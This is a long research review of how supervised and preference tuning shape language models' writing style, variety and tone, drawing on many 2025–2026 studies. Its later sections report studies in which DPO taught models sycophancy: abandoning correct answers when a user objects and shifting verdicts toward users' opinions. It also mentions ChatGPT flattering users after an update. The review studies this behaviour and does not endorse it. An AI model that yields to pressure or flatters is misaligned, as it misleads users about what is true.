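The last candidate is an impersonal tone, for which Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a measure. They used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to calculate whether a text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

human-like tone = log [(P(He said + text) + P(She said + text)) ÷ P(It said + text)]

"Hello!" gets a positive score and a piece of computer code gets a negative one. The same method was used for other qualities. For status, it compared verbs such as "commanded" and "proclaimed" with verbs such as "pleaded" and "asked".

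In five preference datasets, the preferred answers were on average less human-like than the rejected ones. The largest gap was about 4%, in a dataset with many questions about values and controversial subjects. The preferred answers also scored as more distant, less warm and higher in status. Among chatbots' answers in general, human-like tone correlated positively with social closeness (0.87) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with status (−0.80).

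This result is the closest match so far between raters' choices and an authoritative register. An answer that sounds less like a friend and more like a proclamation is slightly more likely to be preferred. But GPT-2 calculates the status score from the same words as the score for human-like tone, so the two may be correlated partly because both depend on the same pronouns and pleasantries. Also, one of the five datasets contains AI feedback rather than people's choices.

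The preference may be for directness more than for impersonality. The measure uses only the first 300 characters, so an opening such as "I'll be happy to assist you" has a large effect on it. In one pair that Cheng and colleagues print, the rejected answer begins with a greeting and a statement about being a responsible assistant, while the preferred one begins with the file the user asked for. When the user's message was a greeting, people preferred the more human-like reply.

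Cheng and colleagues also briefly tested how preference optimization affects tone. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on 500 ordinary preference pairs, chosen without regard to tone, and its answers became less human-like. The effect was stronger when they used 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. The starting model had already been tuned, so the first result shows the change directly, but only for a small amount of additional preference training.

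People preferred the less human-like model for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some called the original "too friendly" or objected to a machine claiming to be sorry, while others liked it for being personable.

Arena's figures seem to conflict with this, since cheerful answers beat neutral ones there. The two findings are compatible if people like enthusiasm about their question but not polite filler before the answer. Arena's win rates also aren't adjusted for length or for which models wrote the cheerful answers. Once LMArena adjusted for these, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The results suggest a weak preference for getting to the point and no general preference for a cold or solemn voice.

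### Style as part of a useful answer

Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the textbook cited in the first section, that treating a preference for style as an error to be corrected, as it has appeared so far, misunderstands RLHF. Style is closely tied to the information it presents, and people value it for its own sake, which is why a retelling of familiar history can become a bestseller. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, which did very well on Arena, and whose success is commonly attributed to their being more succinct and more fun than their rivals. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, rose ten places on Arena after preference training. Its answers became longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped readers.

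Lambert accepts that developers often go too far. Many models from 2023 and 2024 scored well with LLM judges by being chatty but did poorly in real use. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) supports Lambert's point with its finding that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of quality.

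A preference for structure is legitimate when the structure helps the reader. Numbered steps help someone assembling a bookcase find their place again, but in an argument they can hide how one point depends on another. If raters preferred structure where it was useful, the strength of their preference should vary by task. This is consistent with Caoui's results, in which formatting helped most with information and practical guidance. A reward model that learned this difference would serve readers well, but one that gave every list the same bonus would repeat the mistake that the Skywork models made with jargon.

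A clear layout may help readers find an answer's mistakes, or it may make the answer seem more credible, so that they are less likely to look for any. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same flawed answer as a list and as plain paragraphs, then comparing how quickly they find what they need and how often they notice the flaw. None of the studies described here did this, so the effect of structure on readers remains untested.

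## Preference for familiar text and the loss of variety

Besides visible features such as lists, length and jargon, raters may favour predictable text, though they would never name predictability as a reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer text to which a base model gives a high probability, even when a less probable answer is just as correct. They call this typicality bias and use it to explain mode collapse, the tendency of tuned models to repeatedly give much the same answer. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it replied every time that a car got a flat tire because it "ran over a fork in the road".

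A bias toward familiar text could change a model's style even if raters had no opinion about formality or confidence, because some styles are more predictable than others.

### From typicality bias to a single answer

The hypothesis draws on psychological research. People tend to like what they have met before, and they judge text that is easy to process to be better and truer. Zhang and colleagues measure an answer's typicality by its log-probability under a base model, since the base model learned to predict a very large sample of human writing. They then split the reward into two parts:

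reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The number α sets how much typicality counts. If the base model is also the starting model for RLHF, the tilting formula from the first section gives

new probability ∝ base probability × exp[(true quality + α × log(base probability)) ÷ β]

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Since exp[(α/β) × log p] is the same as p^(α/β), this simplifies to

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

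Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1, and equally good answers keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from the less probable of these answers to the more probable ones.

Suppose a model can answer a question in a formal or a plain way, both versions are equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. With α at 0.57, one of the values that Zhang and colleagues estimate, the split changes as follows:

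| β | Exponent | Formal | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 99% | 1% |

The plain version nearly disappears, although no rater thought it worse.

### Estimating the bias

The estimate comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure predictability and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

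In four other datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 54–62% of pairs. These figures are weaker evidence about human taste because they are not adjusted for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the labels for one dataset.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. An answer that rambles or breaks off is both hard to predict and less helpful, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a reasonable dislike of bad writing.

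A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the exponent at a β of 0.1 should be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The 60/40 split would then become 61/39.

The bias could still matter a good deal where one style is more predictable per token than another. If d is the gap between the two styles in average log-probability per token, the tilt multiplies the odds of the more predictable style by exp(αd/β). With β at 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, about half the standard deviation of the gaps in HelpSteer, the share of formal answers would rise from 60% to 89% if they were more predictable. If the plain answers were more predictable, their share would rise from 40% to 79%. On this reading, a style that the base model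 uses less often can become the more common one if its wording is more predictable.

(The derivation also assumes that training starts from the base model. When it starts from the SFT model, as it normally does, the two probabilities don't combine into a single power.)

### Collapse without a taste for the familiar

Typicality bias isn't needed to explain mode collapse, since the tilt can amplify any small majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters disagree, standard RLHF and DPO amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. It traces this to the penalty for leaving the starting model, which does two jobs at once:

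−β × divergence = β × (average log of the starting probability) + β × (entropy of the new model)

The first term rewards text that the starting model would have written, and the second, entropy, rewards variety. The proposed remedy gives the two terms separate weights. With weight b on the first and a on the second, the solution becomes

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(b/a) × exp(reward ÷ a)

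A developer can then train for more variety without also training the model to stay closer to where it began. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, typicality bias would change the exponent to (b + α)/a, so setting b = a − α would cancel the bias exactly.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train three models towards one side of contrasts in cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side in nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched it. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and the ability to answer from the other side declined more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model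 was weaker.

These experiments concern values, and the training was deliberately one-sided. Ordinary tuning seems to damage register less, since GPT-3.5 Turbo could still match many human texts in completion mode.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

If the variety survives in the tuned model, a different prompt might recover it. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a request for a whole distribution of jokes should get the most typical distribution, which would resemble the one the base model learned. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five responses, each with a numerical probability. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

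Variety here is one minus the average similarity between answers, computed with a model that represents texts as lists of numbers. In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests. On poems, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO kept 24% of its base model's variety with ordinary requests and 67% with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained more from verbalized sampling than smaller ones, whose writing sometimes got worse.

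People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Plain list of responses | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain, so the probabilities contributed little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o had to produce 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8% of the possibilities, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

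The probabilities are more useful when the goal is to reproduce how often people give each answer. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of people and models on psychological experiments, had Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the spread of human responses. On text tasks, its stated distributions had a median divergence of 0.11 from the human ones, compared with 0.29 for ten separate samples. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for most general-purpose models, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the weakness of repeated sampling to tuning. These results support the idea that tuned models retain information about variety that their ordinary answers don't reflect, but they don't show whether raters caused the loss.

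More varied content also does not guarantee a more human register. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding whether to give to a charity. Verbalized sampling brought the donations and the range of vocabulary closer to those of real participants, but the replies remained harder to read than the human ones.

### Predictable writers and their judgements

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether a model that learns to write more predictably also comes to prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, a developer who used tuned models as judges would reinforce the loss of variety with every round of training.

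They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure predictability, they used the base model of the other family, which had no part in the writer's training, and calculated

surprise = average of −log(probability of each token, given the prompt and the story so far)

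Tuned models wrote more predictable stories than their base models, with 7.0–9.2% less surprise for OLMo 2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr. Nearly all of this drop came with SFT, and it shrank slightly after DPO, whereas typicality bias in the preference data should have made it grow. DPO did make the writing more typical of each model family, though not more typical in general. Each family's final model scored the DPO stories as more familiar than the SFT stories, relative to its own base model.

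Each version judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Nik Khah and Bahreini recorded the probability it gave to each choice and estimated how that probability changed with the difference in surprise between the two stories, holding length fixed. When the models were asked which story was better, no tuned model's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. Because the study used only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

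The preference was small to begin with. A difference of one unit of surprise per token moved the OLMo 2 judges 5 to 7 points towards the more predictable story and the Zephyr judges slightly towards the less predictable one. At an α of 0.57, the same difference would move human raters by about 14 points, but that α was estimated from HelpSteer answers, which are very different from these stories.

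Tuning did make judges in both families favour longer stories more strongly when asked which story was more *creative*. Their answers also stopped being useful as judgments of creativity. Both base models preferred a story to a scrambled copy of its own words, but Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

The experiment can't rule out typicality bias in people, because no human raters took part in the main comparison. It also doesn't show that LLM judges in general are free of this bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give predictable text higher scores than people do, whoever wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise finds that different judges share a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Such a preference could exist before tuning and remain about the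 same afterwards.

In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini found it hard to separate predictability from quality when they tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr that were still good. Asking for a response with a probability below 10%, as verbalized sampling does, made the stories no less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature, which gives improbable words a better chance, made them less predictable, but some contradicted themselves. In one, a character says that a river vanished centuries ago, then asks why it is missing from the map. The researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight. If HelpSteer's unpredictable answers had similar faults, its raters may have been marking them down for incoherence.

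### Too uniform or too varied

Variety can also err in the other direction. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the variety of models' answers with that of people's. Their measure starts from the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers:

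collision ratio = chance that two model answers match ÷ chance that two human answers match

The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If people split 60/40 and a model splits 94/6, the chance that two random answers match is 0.52 for people and 0.89 for the model, so the ratio is 1.7.

They tested four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10. For programming problems, they measured how similar the programs' structure was instead of counting exact matches. Both Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied. Ratios across the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

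Tuning therefore doesn't always make a model's output less varied than people's. This limits the typicality hypothesis without refuting it, because the hypothesis predicts only a loss of variety compared with the base model. If the base model's programs were much more varied than people's, the tuned model's could be less varied than the base model's and still more varied than people's.

More supervised fine-tuning on human answers brought the models closer to the human level from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1, although a smaller number of examples had first made Qwen3.5-2B much too uniform on one survey. Preference training may not be correctable in this way. Skobelev and colleagues divide its gap from human variety into two parts:

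total gap = gap from limited data and imperfect training + gap built into the objective

More data can shrink only the first part. Typicality bias would belong to the second part, because a larger sample of raters with the same bias would reproduce it more precisely. They did not test this.

### Which register is typical

The formula for typicality bias predicts that the most typical kind of answer to a prompt will dominate, and it doesn't refer to authority. The joke about the flat tire isn't authoritative, and neither are the stories that Zhang and colleagues got by asking for one that began "Without a goodbye". In all three examples they print, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. The typical answer to a medical question probably resembles the prose of health websites, so the same bias would favour text that sounds like an expert.

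Which outputs are typical can also depend on small details of the prompt, at least before tuning. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, had OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models make random choices, such as picking a digit, after 100 different openings, some playful ("drum roll... your lucky number is:") and some formal. The base models favoured different numbers after different openings. After SFT the opening hardly mattered, and the models' choices closely matched the base model's choices after one particular opening. Preference training and later stages mostly concentrated the choices on numbers that were already common.

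If prose works the same way, the dominant register would be one the base model already used in some setting, and the example answers would determine which setting. Raters would then strengthen a register they had not chosen. This is speculative, because Samanta and colleagues could identify the original distribution only when there were few possible outputs.

Typicality bias could explain why a model keeps returning to the same answer, but some of the style changes described earlier must have another cause. A preference for familiar text should make invented dialogue more like ordinary talk, but tuned models write dialogue that is less like it. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 should also make rare choices rarer, yet the rare word "nuanced" became much more common after tuning.

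Familiarity may still affect how far people believe a text. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues suggests that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. If so, predictable wording makes a text more believable. Academic prose would often seem less believable, because most people find it hard to read. The raters who rejected jargon would be showing this preference for familiar wording.

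## Which training stage changes the style

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a base model with a finished assistant, which cannot separate the effect of example answers from the effect of preferences. The Allen Institute for AI makes a closer comparison possible by publishing checkpoints (saved copies) of its OLMo and Tülu models after each stage of tuning: SFT on example answers, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR on tasks whose results a program can check. If a habit is fully present after SFT, the model's own preference training did not cause it. If it appears or grows between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the preference pairs are the likely cause.

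By this test, SFT accounts for a large part of the change in style, and DPO usually adds to it. But the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of preferences, because preferences can also shape the SFT examples, and some preference pairs don't record what anyone preferred.

### Does tuning change the style at all?

Looking for the responsible stage assumes that tuning changes the style in the first place. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that tuning does not make models' style any less human. Mahapatra had 13 models write 1,000 texts each in response to 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. The texts were then searched for 24 features, including headings, lists, semicolons, hedges and phrases like "delve into". For each feature,

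amplification = rate in the model's texts ÷ rate in human texts

Four of the models had both a base and a tuned version. The table shows their amplification, averaged over the features:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

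None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that the "AI voice" does not come from tuning. But three of the four averages more than doubled. Even a thirteenfold increase had a p-value of 0.26, which shows that the test has very little power, so the lack of a significant difference is no evidence that the two versions write alike.

The power is low because a few rare features dominate the averages. Headings make up more than 80% of the tuned OLMo model's average, since it used them at about 2,100 times the rate in Dolma, the text collection that served as its human baseline. The other three models were compared with the Pile, where headings are about 800 times as common as in Dolma. Against the Pile, the same OLMo texts would have only 2.6 times the human rate of headings. The one decrease also depends on a rare feature, "delve into", which supplies about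 60% of base Llama 3.1's average and occurs less than once per million tokens in the human baseline. The Mistral comparison also uses different versions, 0.3 for the base model and 0.2 for the tuned one. These averages are too unstable to measure an effect of tuning or rule one out.

Mahapatra's alternative explanation, which deserves more attention than the p-values, is that people mostly ask models to explain things, so models draw on the explanatory part of what they learned, and once a text contains one heading, more are likely to follow. This is close to the rival explanation in the first section. It might also explain why the gap between base and tuned models looks small here, because all 15 prompts asked for exposition and would have pushed the base models towards headings and lists too. However, Pythia 410M, a base model trained on text from before ChatGPT, had an average amplification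 of only 1.13 on the same prompts. Newer base models may have picked up some of the style from chatbot text on the web, although Pythia is also by far the smallest model in the comparison.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer difference with a better-matched design. They had base and tuned versions of the same models continue the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length, and filtered out incoherent text from the base models. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

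They also measured how much each text overlapped with a large collection of writing from before 2023. For every word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs somewhere in the collection, then took the average:

overlap = (length of run from word 1 + … + length of run from word N) ÷ N

In all five kinds of text, human continuations had the most overlap and tuned models' continuations the least.

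The base models received only the opening, while the tuned models received it inside a chat request. When Anand and colleagues gave three tuned models the bare opening as well, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for these models' texts than for the base models' texts. So tuning does make text more recognizable, though detection rates don't show what the detectors recognized. Detectors are presumably also trained on the output of chatbots, nearly all of which are tuned, so they may miss some base-model text just because their training data contained little of it.

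### Where the variety goes

There is more stage-by-stage evidence on the loss of variety than on other changes in style. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They generated 16 answers from each checkpoint to every prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. OLMo 3 suits this question because its developers trained several lines of models from one base. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

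| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93%, so RLVR on its own need not remove much variety.

DPO removed almost six times as much variety from Instruct as from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's example answers came from only two models, and imitating them left little variety for DPO to remove, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. However, the two lines are not independent, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT. This second round of SFT raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. SFT can therefore reduce or increase variety, depending on the examples and the starting point.

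Variety of meaning is also distinct from style. On a fiction-writing task, the Think model told more similar stories than the base model but used more varied wording. Its answers scored 0.20 for variety of meaning, compared with the base model's 0.54, and 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured narrowing from one token to the next instead of from one answer to the next. The measure is the branching factor:

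branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

A branching factor of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For OLMo 2 13B, the reductions were 14.9% from SFT and 25.6% from DPO. Which stage had the larger effect therefore differed between two sizes of the same model family, tuned by the same developer.

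Yang repeated the measurement on a different open pipeline. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. From there, DPO lowered it to 2.17 and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF with a separate reward model, to 2.19, so the choice between the two evidently mattered little here. A version of DPO that keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more variety than either.

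SFT has more variety to remove in such comparisons because it comes first. A fairer comparison would also apply DPO directly to a base model, as RL-Zero does with RLVR.

A narrower model can also be more confident in its mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures how often Tülu 3 gave a high probability to a wrong answer. The share rose from 0.28% of answers in the base model to 1.16% after SFT, and rose further with DPO and RLVR. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length could not explain the increase. The paper measures confidence by the model's probabilities, which its wording may or may not reflect.

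Tuning may not have to teach a model much to produce this narrowing. Yang generated answers with the base version of Llama 3 70B, and a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of the supplied words came near the beginning of an answer, and the large model's branching factor then fell towards the level of tuned models. Apparently the base model could already write in the narrow style and needed only a few typical opening words, such as "Sure", to begin doing so. If so, a training stage can change the style of a whole answer mainly by changing how it begins.

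### When habits of form appear

Openings are also among the features that differ most between finished models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 current models on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they calculated

similarity = (distance between random answers − distance between models) ÷ (distance between random answers − distance within a model)

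The score is 1 if two models' answers to a prompt are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as answers picked at random. It was 0.905 for overall meaning, but only 0.115 for how answers open and 0.101 for how they close. Use of headings also varied a good deal between models (0.242).

To see when such habits arise, Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Many of the distinctive conventions were already pronounced after SFT. DPO then reduced the distance in overall meaning between the two models' outputs from 0.252 to 0.172, and RLVR reduced it to 0.164. By the end of training, the models differed more in their headings, openings and closings than they had after SFT, but less in how densely they used lists. Their vocabularies diverged during DPO and moved closer again during RLVR.

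The two models converged only partly in form and content. If preference training pushed every model towards one authoritative format, they should have converged in both. But the distances between the models don't show which way either is moving, because they would stay the same if both models became equally more formal. Qiu and colleagues also treat the base models only as a rough reference, because those models needed sample answers in the prompt to respond at all.

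DPO's own effect is easier to see in fiction. For *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*. Using a model that represents style separately from content, they measured how far the continuations were from the human authors' style and how much style varied from story to story.

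| Checkpoint | Distance from human style | Variety across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model received only the story's opening, while the others also received an instruction to continue it, so the change from the base model to SFT combines the effects of training and the prompt. The SFT and DPO models were both given the instruction, and from SFT to DPO the distance from human style grew by almost a third while variety fell by about 40%. This is good evidence that DPO changed the style of this model's fiction beyond any change from SFT.

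The resulting style was calmer and showed fewer signs of expertise. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 47% of the base model's continuations, 20% of the human ones and 7.5% of the final model's. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the final model, compared with 29% in human writing. The final model continued *New Yorker* stories and amateur stories in much the same style, which was closer to the amateurs'. The neutral tone mostly made these stories flatter, though it might sound authoritative in an encyclopedia.

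Anand and colleagues conclude instead that SFT generally leaves the strongest signature. To compare the stages, they removed from each checkpoint a pattern of internal activity that separates tuned models from base models, and measured how far detection rates fell. For Tülu 3, removing the pattern lowered Pangram's detection rate by 12 to 59 points at the SFT checkpoint, depending on the kind of text, but by no more than 12 at the DPO checkpoint. OLMo 3 does not fit the conclusion. Its rate rose for four of the five kinds of text at the SFT checkpoint, and the largest fall, 22 points, was at the DPO checkpoint.

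Even the Tülu result is hard to interpret, because the finished model still had the recognizable style. Pangram flagged 99% of its texts when nothing had been removed. A smaller fall in detection after DPO could mean the style had become harder to remove, perhaps because it no longer depended on a single pattern. The raw detection rate at each stage would be a simpler guide to when the style appears.

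Another approach is to search the training data for words that a model uses unusually often. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of them. One of the models was a version of OLMo 3, whose training data are public. Hamilton and Mimno found the words in only 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for RLVR.

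The higher rates in the later stages suggest, but don't establish, that preference data had a disproportionate influence. SFT supplied most of the examples, 2,092 compared with 548 from DPO, because it used ten times as many stories. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. DPO trains the model on the contrast between the two answers, so if rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would have done little to make the model favour lighthouses.

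### Preferences inherited through example answers

Even a large SFT effect would not rule out preferences as a cause of the style, because much of the SFT data comes from other models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3's Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The examples for the Instruct line came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences.

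If OLMo learned a confident style from GPT-4's answers, a comparison of its checkpoints would point to SFT as the source, even though the style may have begun with the preferences of another company's raters. Typicality bias could still be a cause, since the raters for the older models may have had it even if OLMo's own preference data show no sign of it. A developer can also pass on a habit this way from one of its own models to the next, as one of the OpenAI cases in the next section shows.

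OLMo may have inherited a habit from GPT-4, but that would not show that preference training gave GPT-4 the habit. GPT-4 also learned from example answers, and some of its style may have come from the people who wrote them.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the inherited effect. A developer would have the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one open model answer the same prompts, then fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on each set of answers. Neither copy would have any preference training, so if the copy trained on the DPO answers wrote more formally or confidently, the difference must have come from the preference training of the model that wrote those answers. The checkpoints are public, but none of the studies discussed here tried this.

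### Preference pairs from a strong and a weak model

A change that appears at the DPO stage need not reflect anyone's preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO pairs used for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. In 125,000 of them, the winner is an answer by Qwen3-32B and the loser is an answer by Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size, and nobody compared the two answers. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the answers of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations with several turns.

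The reward that such pairs teach follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Take two answers, A and B, one from each model. The chance that A is the strong model's answer, and therefore the winner, is

P(A wins) = sigmoid(log[strong(A) ÷ weak(A)] − log[strong(B) ÷ weak(B)])

where strong(A) and weak(A) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer A. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward

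r = log(probability under the strong model ÷ probability under the weak model)

DPO on these pairs therefore rewards anything that the strong model does more often than the weak one, whether or not it improves the answer. Suppose the strong model words its answers confidently 60% of the time and the weak model 50% of the time, and they differ in no other way. When only one answer in a pair is confident, it will win 60% of the time. By the tilting formula, with β at 0.1, a model that starts out confident in 10% of its answers would become confident in 87% of them, even though no human or AI rater had expressed a preference for confidence.

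Blank and colleagues show that one trait, agreement with users, can spread in this way. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after RLVR.

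Repeating the DPO stage with only the pairs from the strong model, Qwen3-32B, and the weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the weak model's answers always won, produced a rate of 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo evidently learned the tendency from the contrast between them. SFT on the winning answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that learn from both winning and losing answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

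In 15 further runs with other pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

A developer probably could not have predicted this by reading the preference pairs. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model wrongly gave in to a user. The winning answers agreed with the user's stated view slightly less often than the losing ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%). When the researchers removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, the rate did not fall. The tendency apparently came from small differences across the whole dataset.

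Giving in when a user objects is a matter of behaviour more than register, and it is hardly authoritative. A model could learn from the same pairs to state its answers firmly and to abandon them when challenged. But if faint differences between two models can transmit a tendency to agree, they could presumably also transmit sentence length, headings or a formal tone, which are much easier to see in a text. Blank and colleagues did not measure register, but training with the labels swapped would be a good way to test whether it is transmitted too.

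Other open models also became more agreeable with tuning. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures how far a model's verdict shifts towards the user's stated opinion. The shift grew with tuning in all four open pipelines tested and grew most sharply with DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, where it rose from 19 to 42 points.

For Tülu 3 8B, the effect of DPO depended on where the preference pairs came from. Its developers had a GPT model judge all of the pairs, and the model gave in to challenges slightly less often after DPO. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. After DPO on these pairs, the model gave in more than twice as often as it did after SFT.

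## Two style changes that OpenAI traced to its rewards

Outsiders can compare the outputs of closed models but can't see the rewards used to train them. OpenAI has twice published an account of how its rewards changed the way ChatGPT writes. In April 2025 an update led ChatGPT to flatter its users, and from late 2025 a series of models mentioned goblins more and more often. Both accounts bear on the reward and optimization links, although neither change made ChatGPT sound more like an expert.

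### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

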